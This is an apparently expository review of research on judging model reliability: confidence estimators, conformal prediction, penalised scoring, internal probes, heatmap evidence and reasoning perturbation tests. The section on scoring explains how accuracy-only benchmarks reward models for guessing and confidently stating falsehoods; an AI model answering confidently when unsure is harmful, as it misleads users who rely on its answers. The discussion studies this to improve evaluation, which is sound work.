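A reasoning model may write thousands of words before its answer, which takes a lot of work to check and makes a good confidence score more useful. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) compared ways to estimate whether such an answer is correct. They collected 347,496 reasoning traces from six open-weight models with about 4 to 33 billion parameters, using questions on medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. They trained the estimators on ten datasets and tested them on six others, so the test questions came from new sources.

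| Basis of the confidence estimate | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Probabilities of the words it wrote | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Internal states, read in sequence | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| Internal states, read as a graph of steps | 0.653 | 0.150 |
| Text of the trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Text of the trace, divided into steps | 0.670 | 0.148 |

Stated confidence was the worst-calibrated estimator. Even the best estimator gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 67% of the time, which is too low for a hospital or bank to skip its checks.

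Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration because no method was best at both. The last two rows give little support for this, since the best-calibrated method was only 0.002 behind on AUROC, far less than the variation between models. The benchmark also has no matching test on the training datasets, so it doesn't show how much the change of source reduced performance. A language model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether open-ended answers were correct, and its errors would affect every figure in the table.

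### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead gives a set of candidate answers. Unlike the methods above, it provides a mathematical guarantee that the set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability.

In the simplest version, the tester sets aside n labelled cases that played no part in training. For each one, they compute a score that is high when the model did badly, such as

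s = 1 − (probability the model gave to the correct answer).

With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the tester takes the 90th smallest score as the threshold q. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score is at most q. If q is 0.85, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives an X-ray probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 30% for a collapsed lung and 10% for healthy, the set contains pneumonia and a collapsed lung.

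The guarantee is that

P(correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the permitted error rate, here 10%. It holds even for a poor model, although a poor model will need larger sets. It requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable.

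This reasoning no longer works after a shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the new case is no longer equally likely to be any one of the points in the combined data. If a new scanner produces images that are harder for the model, high scores become more common. When 25% of new cases score above q, the sets contain the correct answer only 75% of the time, although the stated coverage is still 90%.

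If the tester knows what changed, they can sometimes restore the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each of the old cases by how much more common its input is in the new setting:

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x).

Suppose half of the original patients are over 60, compared with 80% at a new clinic. The original threshold covers 98% of younger patients and 82% of older ones, or 90% overall. At the new clinic, it would cover only about 85% (0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 82%). The weighted method chooses a new threshold by counting each older patient in the original data 1.6 times and each younger one 0.4 times. This raises the threshold enough to bring average coverage at the clinic back to 90%.

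To calculate these weights, the tester must know the ratio or estimate it accurately from many unlabelled cases. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that the method also assumes a pure covariate shift. Correct weights for age therefore won't restore coverage if the clinic's radiologists define the disease differently. More general versions can handle such changes, but they require the ratio for inputs and answers together, which nobody can work out from unlabelled images alone.

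*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) instead limits how much coverage can be lost, and the loss is small if the data are close to exchangeable. This is reassuring for gradual changes, but a user facing a new shift may not know whether it is slight. Researchers are still extending the guarantees, for example to forecasts of a whole probability distribution in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026).

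Like calibration, the coverage guarantee is an average over cases, so coverage can be low in some groups even without a shift. Older patients in the example had only 82% coverage from the start. Coverage can also be high when the sets are too large to be useful, since a set that lists every possible diagnosis always contains the correct one but doesn't help a doctor. Testers therefore need to report the size of the sets and the coverage in important groups.

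### Accuracy scores reward guessing

A model with informative confidence can abstain when it is unsure, but ordinary accuracy gives it no credit for abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason language models continue to state falsehoods confidently. If a correct answer scores 1, and both an error and "I don't know" score 0, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining.

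Developers who select and train models to do well on such tests will therefore favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. They think adding separate tests for hallucination would not be enough while the main benchmarks still penalise uncertainty.

One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t / (1 − t) points for each error. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* quotes an example with a threshold of 75%, where a correct answer scores 1, an error costs 3 and "I don't know" scores 0. The expected score for answering is

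p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3.

At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain and score 0. At 80% it is +0.2, so the model should answer. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

This rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right, while another answers 65, gets 60 right and abstains on the other 35. The first has the higher accuracy, 70% against 60%. With the penalty, the first scores 70 − 90 = −20 and the second scores 60 − 15 = 45. Such a penalty would matter in the news test by Kini and colleagues, where distilled reasoning models refused fewer questions about events that couldn't have been in their training data.

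The right confidence threshold depends on the use. Someone brainstorming product names may want every guess, while a pharmacist checking a dose may want an answer only at 99% confidence, which implies a penalty of 99 points for a wrong answer. The talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the term "behavioral calibration" for the aim that a model abstain whenever its confidence is below the threshold for that context.

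The penalty makes abstaining better than giving an answer that is likely to be wrong, but a model still needs confidence that is accurate enough to decide when to abstain. Suppose a shift leaves a model 80% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time. At 80% confidence, the expected gain from answering is 0.2 points per question, so the model answers, but it loses 0.6 points per question on average. A model like C, with 80% confidence in everything, would also answer every question. Testers could learn more by reporting accuracy and coverage alongside the penalised score, since the score alone cannot show whether a model lost points because it couldn't answer correctly or because it chose poorly when to abstain.

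### Can internal signals do better?

If a model's reported confidence is unreliable, its internal computations might still reveal whether an answer is correct. A common method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts correctness from the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes between input and output), but a probe can learn shortcuts too.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to avoid this by using only the parts of the hidden state that cause the answer. In one of their tasks, the model must determine whether an item's price is between two limits. It might first compute whether the price is above the lower limit. The researchers looked for a part of the hidden state that holds such an intermediate result. To check the location, they copied that part from the model's run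 on one question into its run on another and tested whether the answer changed as it should.

Counterfactual simulation assesses a new answer by copying the same part of the model's hidden state from the new question into runs on several questions that the model is known to handle correctly. If those runs consistently give the answer that the copied result implies, the model has probably solved the new question in its usual way.

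Huang and colleagues tested counterfactual simulation mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using five tasks with two shifts each. When they changed the currency format in the price task, the AUROC of an ordinary probe fell from 0.955 to 0.627. After the same change, the model's output probabilities scored 0.631 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.856. Simulation was best in eight of the ten shifted settings. It had no advantage on ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. There it scored 0.785, and output probabilities scored 0.810. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions share little beyond their format, so researchers know only a small part of how the model solves them.

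These experiments used output probabilities as the baseline, so they don't directly test whether internal signals are better than confidence stated in words. The benchmark of reasoning models included that comparison, and most methods based on internal states did better than stated confidence, though only moderately.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied the causal methods to programming in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each program was correct. The team used tests to find out which verdicts were right, and compared ways to predict this without running the code. The "causal probe" in the table is a simple classifier applied to the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. The figures are AUROCs, which are averaged over programming languages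 in the first two columns.

| Model and method | Same language | New language | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, output probability | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3-Coder, ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-Coder, counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3-Coder, causal probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 |
| gpt-oss, output probability | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.598 |
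| gpt-oss, ordinary probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.478 |
| gpt-oss, counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.572 |
| gpt-oss, causal probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.599 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the causal methods kept most of their advantage when the programming language changed. The causal probe did as well as counterfactual simulation and needed no extra runs of the model. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

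The last column shows a harder shift. The team trained the predictors on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and tested them on BigCodeBench, where programs have to use existing software libraries. For Qwen3-Coder, every trained method did slightly worse than chance. When the two benchmarks were swapped, the causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70 for the same model, only slightly above the 0.67 for its output probability.

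The results were different for predicting whether the program itself was correct. For Qwen3-Coder, output probability scored almost the same after the change of language (0.755) as before it (0.759). The ordinary probe fell from 0.878 to 0.790, still slightly above output probability, and the causal methods had no clear advantage over other trained methods. For gpt-oss, no trained method was significantly better than output probability after the change.

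Much of the predictors' success came from identifying hard problems. On Qwen3-Coder without a shift, a probe given only the problem, before the model wrote any code, scored 0.891, while a probe also given the program scored 0.886. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem in a new language, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64. These signals can therefore help a team decide which problems need more testing, but they are poor at choosing the correct program from several attempts at one problem. An agent's confidence may likewise reflect the difficulty of a task more than the success of a particular run.

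## Are correct image classifications based on valid evidence?

A classifier that recognises wolves by the snow around them can make correct, high-confidence predictions from invalid evidence. To find such cases, researchers check whether the parts of an image that influenced a prediction show the object. The result depends on how well they can identify those parts and on what they count as valid evidence.

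### Four possible outcomes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: On the Effects of Fine-tuning Towards Vision-Language Model's Prediction Rationality*, sort predictions into four groups:

| | Valid evidence | Invalid evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right prediction | RR | RW |
| Wrong prediction | WR | WW |

They define two measures from these groups. Prediction Trustworthiness (PT) is the share of correct predictions that have valid evidence, and Inference Reliability (IR) is the share of predictions with valid evidence that are correct:

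PT = RR / (RR + RW)

IR = RR / (RR + WR).

Suppose a model classifies 100 images, with 60 in RR, 20 in RW, 10 in WR and 10 in WW. Its accuracy is 80%, its PT is 60/80, or 75%, and its IR is 60/70, or 86%.

### From heatmap to verdict

To find the evidence for a prediction, Wang, Li and colleagues use heatmaps. Their models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention weights to control how much each patch contributes. The heatmap for a class t is

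H = mean over attention heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺,

where A holds the attention weights, ∇A is the change in the score for class t per small change in each weight, ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. A patch is therefore bright if the model attends to it and more attention would raise the score.

The team then compares the heatmap with a mask M, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The relevant mass is the share of the heat that falls on the object:

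relevant mass = Σ(H ⊙ M) / ΣH.

The evidence counts as valid if its relevant mass is at least 50%. The team prefers relevant mass to the more common measure of overlap between heatmap and mask, because overlap penalises a model for using only part of an object. In one example, a heatmap covering a bird's whole body and one concentrated on its head had overlaps of 65.5% and 36.2%, but similar relevant masses of 53.1% and 56.8%.

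Some of the masks are crude. Two of the four main datasets outline each object, but ImageNet and Stanford Dogs have only rectangular boxes, which include some background. If a box fills 60% of an image, a uniform heatmap has a relevant mass of 0.6 and passes, even though it highlights no particular region. Before fine-tuning, PT averaged 89% and 94% on the datasets with boxes, and 69% and 33% on those with outlines. The boxes may not explain the whole difference, since the datasets also show different objects, but PT is still not comparable across datasets.

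The heatmaps also explain the labelled class, not the predicted one. The two are the same for correct predictions, so this doesn't affect PT. For a wrong prediction, the heatmap shows what supported the labelled class, not what led to the mistake, which makes IR harder to interpret.

### The effect of fine-tuning

The experiments used four vision-language models: two versions of OpenAI's CLIP, and Salesforce's ALBEF and BLIP. These models can classify images "zero-shot", without further training, by choosing the class name that best matches the image. Wang, Li and colleagues compared zero-shot classification with three kinds of fine-tuning. Linear probing trains only a new final layer, CLIP-style fine-tuning continues the original training to match images with text, and full fine-tuning, the standard method, trains the whole network on the new labels. The table gives averages over the four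 models and four datasets.

| | Accuracy | PT | IR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 53.74% | 71.26% | 56.65% |
| Linear probing | 72.50% | 64.78% | 75.67% |
| CLIP-style fine-tuning | 80.99% | 67.95% | 81.71% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.63% | 67.01% | 83.52% |

Full fine-tuning lowered PT in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset and raised IR in all of them. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning encourages shortcuts because it rewards accuracy regardless of the evidence used. They attribute the exceptions to the very low zero-shot accuracy of ALBEF and BLIP on a dataset of bird species. But the largest increase in PT under full fine-tuning, from 31% to 55%, was for a CLIP model that classified 52% of the birds correctly before fine-tuning.

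The team repeated part of the experiment with a heatmap based on the gradient alone. For the smaller CLIP model on ImageNet, zero-shot PT was 74.8% instead of 89.4%, and PT after full fine-tuning was 65.8% instead of 86.3%. Fine-tuning lowered PT with either heatmap, but the choice of heatmap changed PT more than fine-tuning did.

They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-C, the corrupted images described earlier. The published charts show the smaller CLIP model under changes in brightness, JPEG compression, speckle noise and frost, at five levels of severity. The fine-tuned versions were more accurate than the zero-shot model and had higher IR, but their PT was lower, meaning that a larger share of their correct answers had invalid evidence. A comparison based only on OOD accuracy would not have shown this.

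### Why PT alone can mislead

PT describes only the correct predictions, so it can fall while the number of predictions that are right on both counts rises. This happened with the larger CLIP model, CLIP-ViT-B/16, on ImageNet. Zero-shot, its accuracy was 63.30% and its PT 87.05%. Multiplying them gives the share of all images with a right prediction and valid evidence:

63.30% × 87.05% = 55.1%.

After full fine-tuning, the figure is 81.19% × 82.98% = 67.4%. The other groups follow from accuracy, PT and IR:

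| Share of all images | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right prediction, valid evidence | 55.1% | 67.4% |
| Right prediction, invalid evidence | 8.2% | 13.8% |
| Wrong prediction, valid evidence | 28.0% | 13.6% |
| Wrong prediction, invalid evidence | 8.7% | 5.3% |

For every 100 images, fine-tuning therefore added about 12 correct predictions based on valid evidence and about six correct predictions based on invalid evidence. Most users would prefer the fine-tuned model, despite its lower PT. But those six matter if the backgrounds will be different when the model is used, because they are the predictions most likely to fail.

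Some of the fall in PT may not involve any change in evidence. The zero-shot model had valid evidence for 87% of the images it got right and 76% of those it got wrong. If fine-tuning had corrected a random selection of the wrong predictions and left every heatmap unchanged, PT would have fallen to 84.7%, accounting for more than half of the observed drop. In other cases the evidence clearly got worse. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, full fine-tuning raised ALBEF's accuracy from 77.0% to 95.9%, but the share of images it classified correctly with valid evidence fell from 58.8% to 47.0%.

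IR mostly repeats accuracy, which is a different weakness. If valid evidence made no difference to whether a prediction was correct, IR would equal accuracy. On average, IR exceeded accuracy by only 2.9 points before fine-tuning and 1.9 points after. The large rise in IR is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuned models use valid evidence better.

Wang, Du and colleagues (June 2026) extend these measures to video from wearable cameras in *Toward Low-Latency Vision-Language Models with Doubly-Correct Predictions in Egocentric Visual Understanding*. They count the object the person is handling as the valid evidence, and check separately whether the model finds it in the right frames (temporal evidence) and the right place (spatial evidence). They also report RR as a share of all cases, which avoids the problem with PT.

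Pruning removes some of a model's weights to make it faster. On one dataset, a crude method that pruned 20% of the weights reduced accuracy from 58.8% to 3.3% but raised spatial PT from 16.5% to 86.4%. The few remaining correct predictions mostly had valid evidence, but RR fell from 10.0% to 1.1%. A better method, tested on kitchen videos, also raised spatial PT, from 27.2% to 32.0%. IR fell from 36.0% to 25.0%, and RR fell from 9.4% to 7.0%.

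Wang, Du and colleagues propose a method that uses the model's heatmaps to decide which weights to keep. At the same pruning level on the kitchen videos, RR was 9.7%. Accuracy in naming the action's verb was 35.9%, compared with 38.1% for the unpruned model. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences, such as that between 9.7% and 9.4%, mean little.

### Adding noise to parts of the image

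Another way to study evidence is to change part of an image and see whether the prediction changes. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, distinguish core features, which are always part of the object, from spurious features, which often appear with the object but aren't part of it. They then measure accuracy after adding noise to one kind of region:

- core accuracy is accuracy with noise in the spurious regions, so the model has to rely on the core ones;
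- spurious accuracy is accuracy with noise in the core regions.

A model that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

Outlining these regions by hand in thousands of images would be very expensive. Singla and Feizi instead used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, because individual neurons near the output of such a network often respond to things people can recognise, such as water or a bird's head. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five most important neurons and showed crowd workers the five images that activated each one most strongly. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five were spurious.

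Each neuron's activation map then served as a mask m for 65 images of the class. The test adds random noise z in proportion to the mask:

x′ = x + σ(z ⊙ m),

where σ sets the strength of the noise. Singla and Feizi chose noise over blacking out the region because networks aren't trained on images with black holes, so a fall in accuracy might only reflect the unfamiliar image.

An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the selected images of drakes (male ducks). Mild noise in any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points. The same noise in a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. The network apparently recognised drakes mainly by their surroundings. Across all the classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core regions.

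Equal accuracy also hid differences between classes. One network correctly classified every selected image of ostriches and triumphal arches. With very strong noise in the spurious regions, its accuracy fell to about 40% for the arches and almost zero for the ostriches.

This is more direct evidence than a heatmap because it shows that the output depends on the region. However, the 65 images for each feature were those in which it was most prominent, and they came from ImageNet's training set, so the drop may be smaller for a typical new photograph of a drake. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that core accuracy covers only the spurious features they found, and that their method may miss features with no particular location, such as a person's gender.

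### When background is valid evidence

Both methods treat the object as the proper evidence, but background can be informative. Drakes spend much of their time on water, so a birdwatcher who sees a distant, blurred shape on a lake reasonably takes the lake into account. Using the water becomes a fault when the model gives it more weight than the bird, or when the model will be used where the association doesn't hold. A single threshold on relevant mass can't distinguish reasonable uses of background from faulty ones.

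The two studies of PT also disagree about how much background to allow. Wang, Du and colleagues argue that missing the object is worse than including some background, since a person guiding a robot can ignore extra highlighting but may miss the object if it isn't highlighted at all. They therefore combine the relevant mass p with r, the heat on the object divided by the area of its mask:

score = 101 · p · r / (100p + r).

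This gives r far more weight than p. Suppose a heatmap covers nearly all of an object (r = 0.9) but puts 80% of its heat on the background (p = 0.2). It scores 0.87, so the evidence counts as valid, but the earlier rule would reject it. A heatmap focused on a bird's head might have p = 0.8 and r = 0.3. It would score 0.30 and fail, although the earlier rule was chosen specifically to accept such evidence. PT figures from the two studies therefore measure different things.

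For some questions, the evidence has to extend beyond one object. *VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) introduces a benchmark for multimodal language models, which can describe and answer questions about images. The benchmark has 1,000 images with masks for 3,011 concepts, including colours, textures, actions and spatial relations. For a relation between two things, the mask may cover the area where they interact.

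Chen and colleagues gave 26 open models the same caption for each image and measured which parts of the image each model attended to for each concept. In the best model, the most-attended point was inside the correct area 38.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for random guessing. For actions and relations, strong attention covered less than 5% of the correct area on average. Models with better attention scores also tended to do better on hallucination tests (r = 0.70 across 16 models), though more capable models might do better at both.

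Low scores don't necessarily mean the models used the wrong evidence. Agreement with the masks was highest in the middle to later layers and dropped sharply near the last one, so the score depends on which layer researchers examine. Attention may also be a poor indicator of which evidence the model used.

### What heatmaps miss

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. They added shortcuts to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, they put a hospital tag on every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty. The other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images of other classes and checked that more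 than 85% of the predictions switched to the associated class. In the sound models used for comparison, fewer than 10% switched.

They compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. When an X-ray contained the tag, the faulty model's heatmaps resembled an ideal heatmap showing only the tag, with scores of 0.65 to 0.81 on the hand X-rays. A user who suspected that the model relied on the tag could therefore confirm it. None of the four heatmap methods was reliable for the blurred background.

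The heatmaps also gave false alarms. On images with a tag, heatmaps from models that ignored the tag still scored 0.41 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. Under the relevant-mass rule, some of these models' correct predictions could count as based on invalid evidence.

Heatmaps could not highlight the tag on images that lacked it. Guided backpropagation produced fairly similar heatmaps for faulty and sound models (similarity of 0.64 to 0.75). The other three methods' heatmaps differed more (0.32 to 0.42), but a hospital with only one model has no sound version to compare it with.

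Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. For a faulty classifier, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with heatmaps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and used a method that measures the influence of a concept the user names. Students in the husky study by Ribeiro and colleagues did much better with highlighted images, probably because the snow was easy to see in the examples they were given.

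These experiments used gradient-based heatmaps, not the attention heatmaps behind PT, but any map of a single image has the same limitation. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to rely on a red patch in its training images. It mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, and Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, highlighted the sheep. A mask test could count this as valid evidence, although the missing patch caused the error. A heatmap would also miss the separation theorem's hidden feature, because that feature is absent from every test image.

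Comparing many heatmaps can help reveal shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examines spectral relevance analysis, which links each heatmap to its most similar neighbours and sorts them into clusters. If a model relies on a tag that appears on 5% of images, the heatmaps for those images may form their own cluster, and a person can inspect a few heatmaps from each cluster instead of thousands. The method can only find a shortcut if some of the images contain it.

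Recent studies also suggest that attention is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), measures of attention accounted for at most 8% of the variation in correctness in each of three vision-language models. This is consistent with the small gap between IR and accuracy. A sensible-looking attention map is therefore little reason to believe a particular answer, though checking evidence can still be useful because a shortcut can produce correct answers. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) recommends using hidden states and the consistency of answers to detect errors, instead of attention.

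## Does a language model still solve a problem when its details change?

Researchers can find out what an image classifier relies on by changing part of the image, and what a language model relies on by changing part of the problem. Some tests keep a problem's logic and change its names, numbers, wording or irrelevant facts, so a model that can solve the original should still succeed. Others keep the surface almost the same and change the logic, so a model that repeats the old solution will fail.

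### One problem in eight versions

Each problem in this table asks how many items the person has at the end. The last two columns give the answers of two imaginary solvers. One has memorised the original problem and answers 38 to anything similar. The other always multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the rest.

| Change | Problem | Correct answer | Memorised answer | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
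| None | Maya buys 6 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 10. | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Names | Omar buys 6 bags of 8 apples and gives away 10. | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Numbers | Maya buys 7 boxes of 9 pencils and gives away 15. | 48 | 38 | 48 |
| Wording | Maya gives away 10 pencils after buying 6 boxes of 8. | 38 | 38 | 52 |
| Irrelevant fact | Maya buys 6 boxes of 8 pencils, of which 5 are red, and gives away 10. | 38 | 38 | 33 |
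| Extra step | Maya buys 6 boxes of 8 pencils, gives away 10 and buys 2 more boxes. | 54 | 38 | 36 |
| Logic | Maya buys 6 boxes of 8 pencils and receives 10 more. | 58 | 38 | 38 |
| Missing fact | Maya buys 6 boxes of pencils and gives away 10. | Unknown | 38 | 60 |

The memorising solver is right whenever the answer is still 38, so rewording the problem can't reveal the memorisation, but changing the numbers does. The pattern solver handles new names and numbers but fails when the order, the relevant facts or the logic change. Only a general procedure gets all eight right. Real models don't fit these types as neatly, and the same model may recall the answer to one problem and work out the answer to another.

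*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes memorisation, pattern completion and reasoning. It defines memorisation as reproducing text almost word for word, which works only if the problem barely changes. Pattern completion, which the paper calls comprehension, relies on learned associations and still works when the problem is paraphrased. In reasoning, the next step and the decision to stop both depend on the intermediate results.

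Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can take two forms. In test-data contamination, the training data include the test questions themselves or near copies, so a model can recall the answers. In task contamination, they include many other questions of the same type. A model that has seen three such questions may have to reason about the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by following a familiar pattern. Changing the numbers in a test question removes the advantage of having memorised its answer, but not the advantage of having trained on 10,000 similar questions.

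### GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a set of over 8,000 grade-school word problems that developers have long used to compare models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each, then ran 25 models on them.

Harder versions of the questions added one or two clauses that required more calculation. Another version, GSM-NoOp, added a statement that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

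The table gives accuracy for six of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
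| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. Their strongest evidence is in the last column, because showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant statement often didn't help, although some weaker models improved a lot. The other columns support a narrower conclusion, because GPT-4o did equally well with new names and numbers, and o1-preview handled two extra clauses about as well as the original questions. These weaknesses were already fading in the strongest models of 2024.

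### Could something else explain the drops?

The drops could also be sampling noise. An accuracy of 87% on 100 questions has a margin of error of almost 7 points, and Gemma's drop with new names and numbers was only slightly larger, at 8 points. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was towards the high end of the 50 new ones, which could be a sign of test-data contamination. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model would have lost a little. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops with new names and numbers are not statistically significant under the assumptions of one critique, by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025).

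The variation between the 50 tests is also less surprising than it looks. Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If it had a 79.1% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be

√(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) = 4.1 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that this is the wrong comparison, because anyone who understands a question should get every version of it right. That standard is fair when only the names change, and the models didn't meet it. But this failure shows only that they make errors on questions they can sometimes solve, not that they can't reason.

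New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma's written answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a solution needs four calculations and errors are independent, 4.3% of the original solutions and 6.6% of the new ones would contain an arithmetic error. On that estimate, arithmetic explains about 2 of the 8 points. In a later comparison on the same templates, *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a model handled grade-school arithmetic reliably in ordinary written reasoning. A method called PAL, in which the model writes a program and a computer runs it, was the least robust. The computer does the arithmetic correctly, but the answer can still be wrong if the model misread the problem when it wrote the program.

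Ambiguity is a bigger concern for GSM-NoOp. In one question, a loaf costs $9 and a muffin costs $3, and the model must work out how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A careful person might do the same, since the word "if" suggests that the donation matters. Other errors are harder to excuse. For example, one question gave current prices and added that prices had been 10% lower the year before, and o1-preview used last year's prices to calculate what the customer owed. Testing people on the same questions would help show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from unfair questions.

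*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes an automatic check on edited questions, in which a language model must confirm that the new text entails the original. This can catch an edit that removes a fact, but it can miss one that adds a relevant fact. For example, if "Maya buys 6 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 10" becomes "Maya buys 6 boxes of 8 pencils, gives away 10 and loses 3", the new text still entails the original, but the number of pencils left changes from 38 to 35. The framework also tests irrelevant sentences separately from on-topic padding, because longer input can lower accuracy even when nothing in it is misleading.

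### Irrelevant conditions in harder mathematics

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, applied the irrelevant-fact test to MATH500, a more advanced set of 500 problems. They had GPT-4.1-mini add one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each problem and called the result Math500-Noop. One original problem defines f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0). The new version adds "given that a = 7 and b = −5". Neither letter appears in the function, so the answer is still 14/3 and the distractor is much less ambiguous than the donated loaves.

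They measured a model's reliance on irrelevant features by its relative drop in accuracy:

Δ% = (acc_MATH500 − acc_Noop) / acc_MATH500.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, had a relative drop of 39% before further training. Fu and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers, and after 2,000 steps the drop was about 17%. They also compared reinforcement learning with distillation on the same data. The distilled model was more accurate on MATH500 but less accurate on Math500-Noop, so a developer who looked only at MATH500 would have preferred the model that was easier to mislead.

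Like the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy, Δ% can't replace the accuracies themselves. These comparisons used models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so they are better evidence about training methods than about today's largest models.

### Which weaknesses remain in 2026?

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition. It only scrambled the text, to avoid changing the arithmetic or the logic. Its 13 methods included reversing the word order, adding "not not" before adjectives, mixing two problems together and writing the text in a zigzag. The prompt explained how to reverse the more elaborate distortions.

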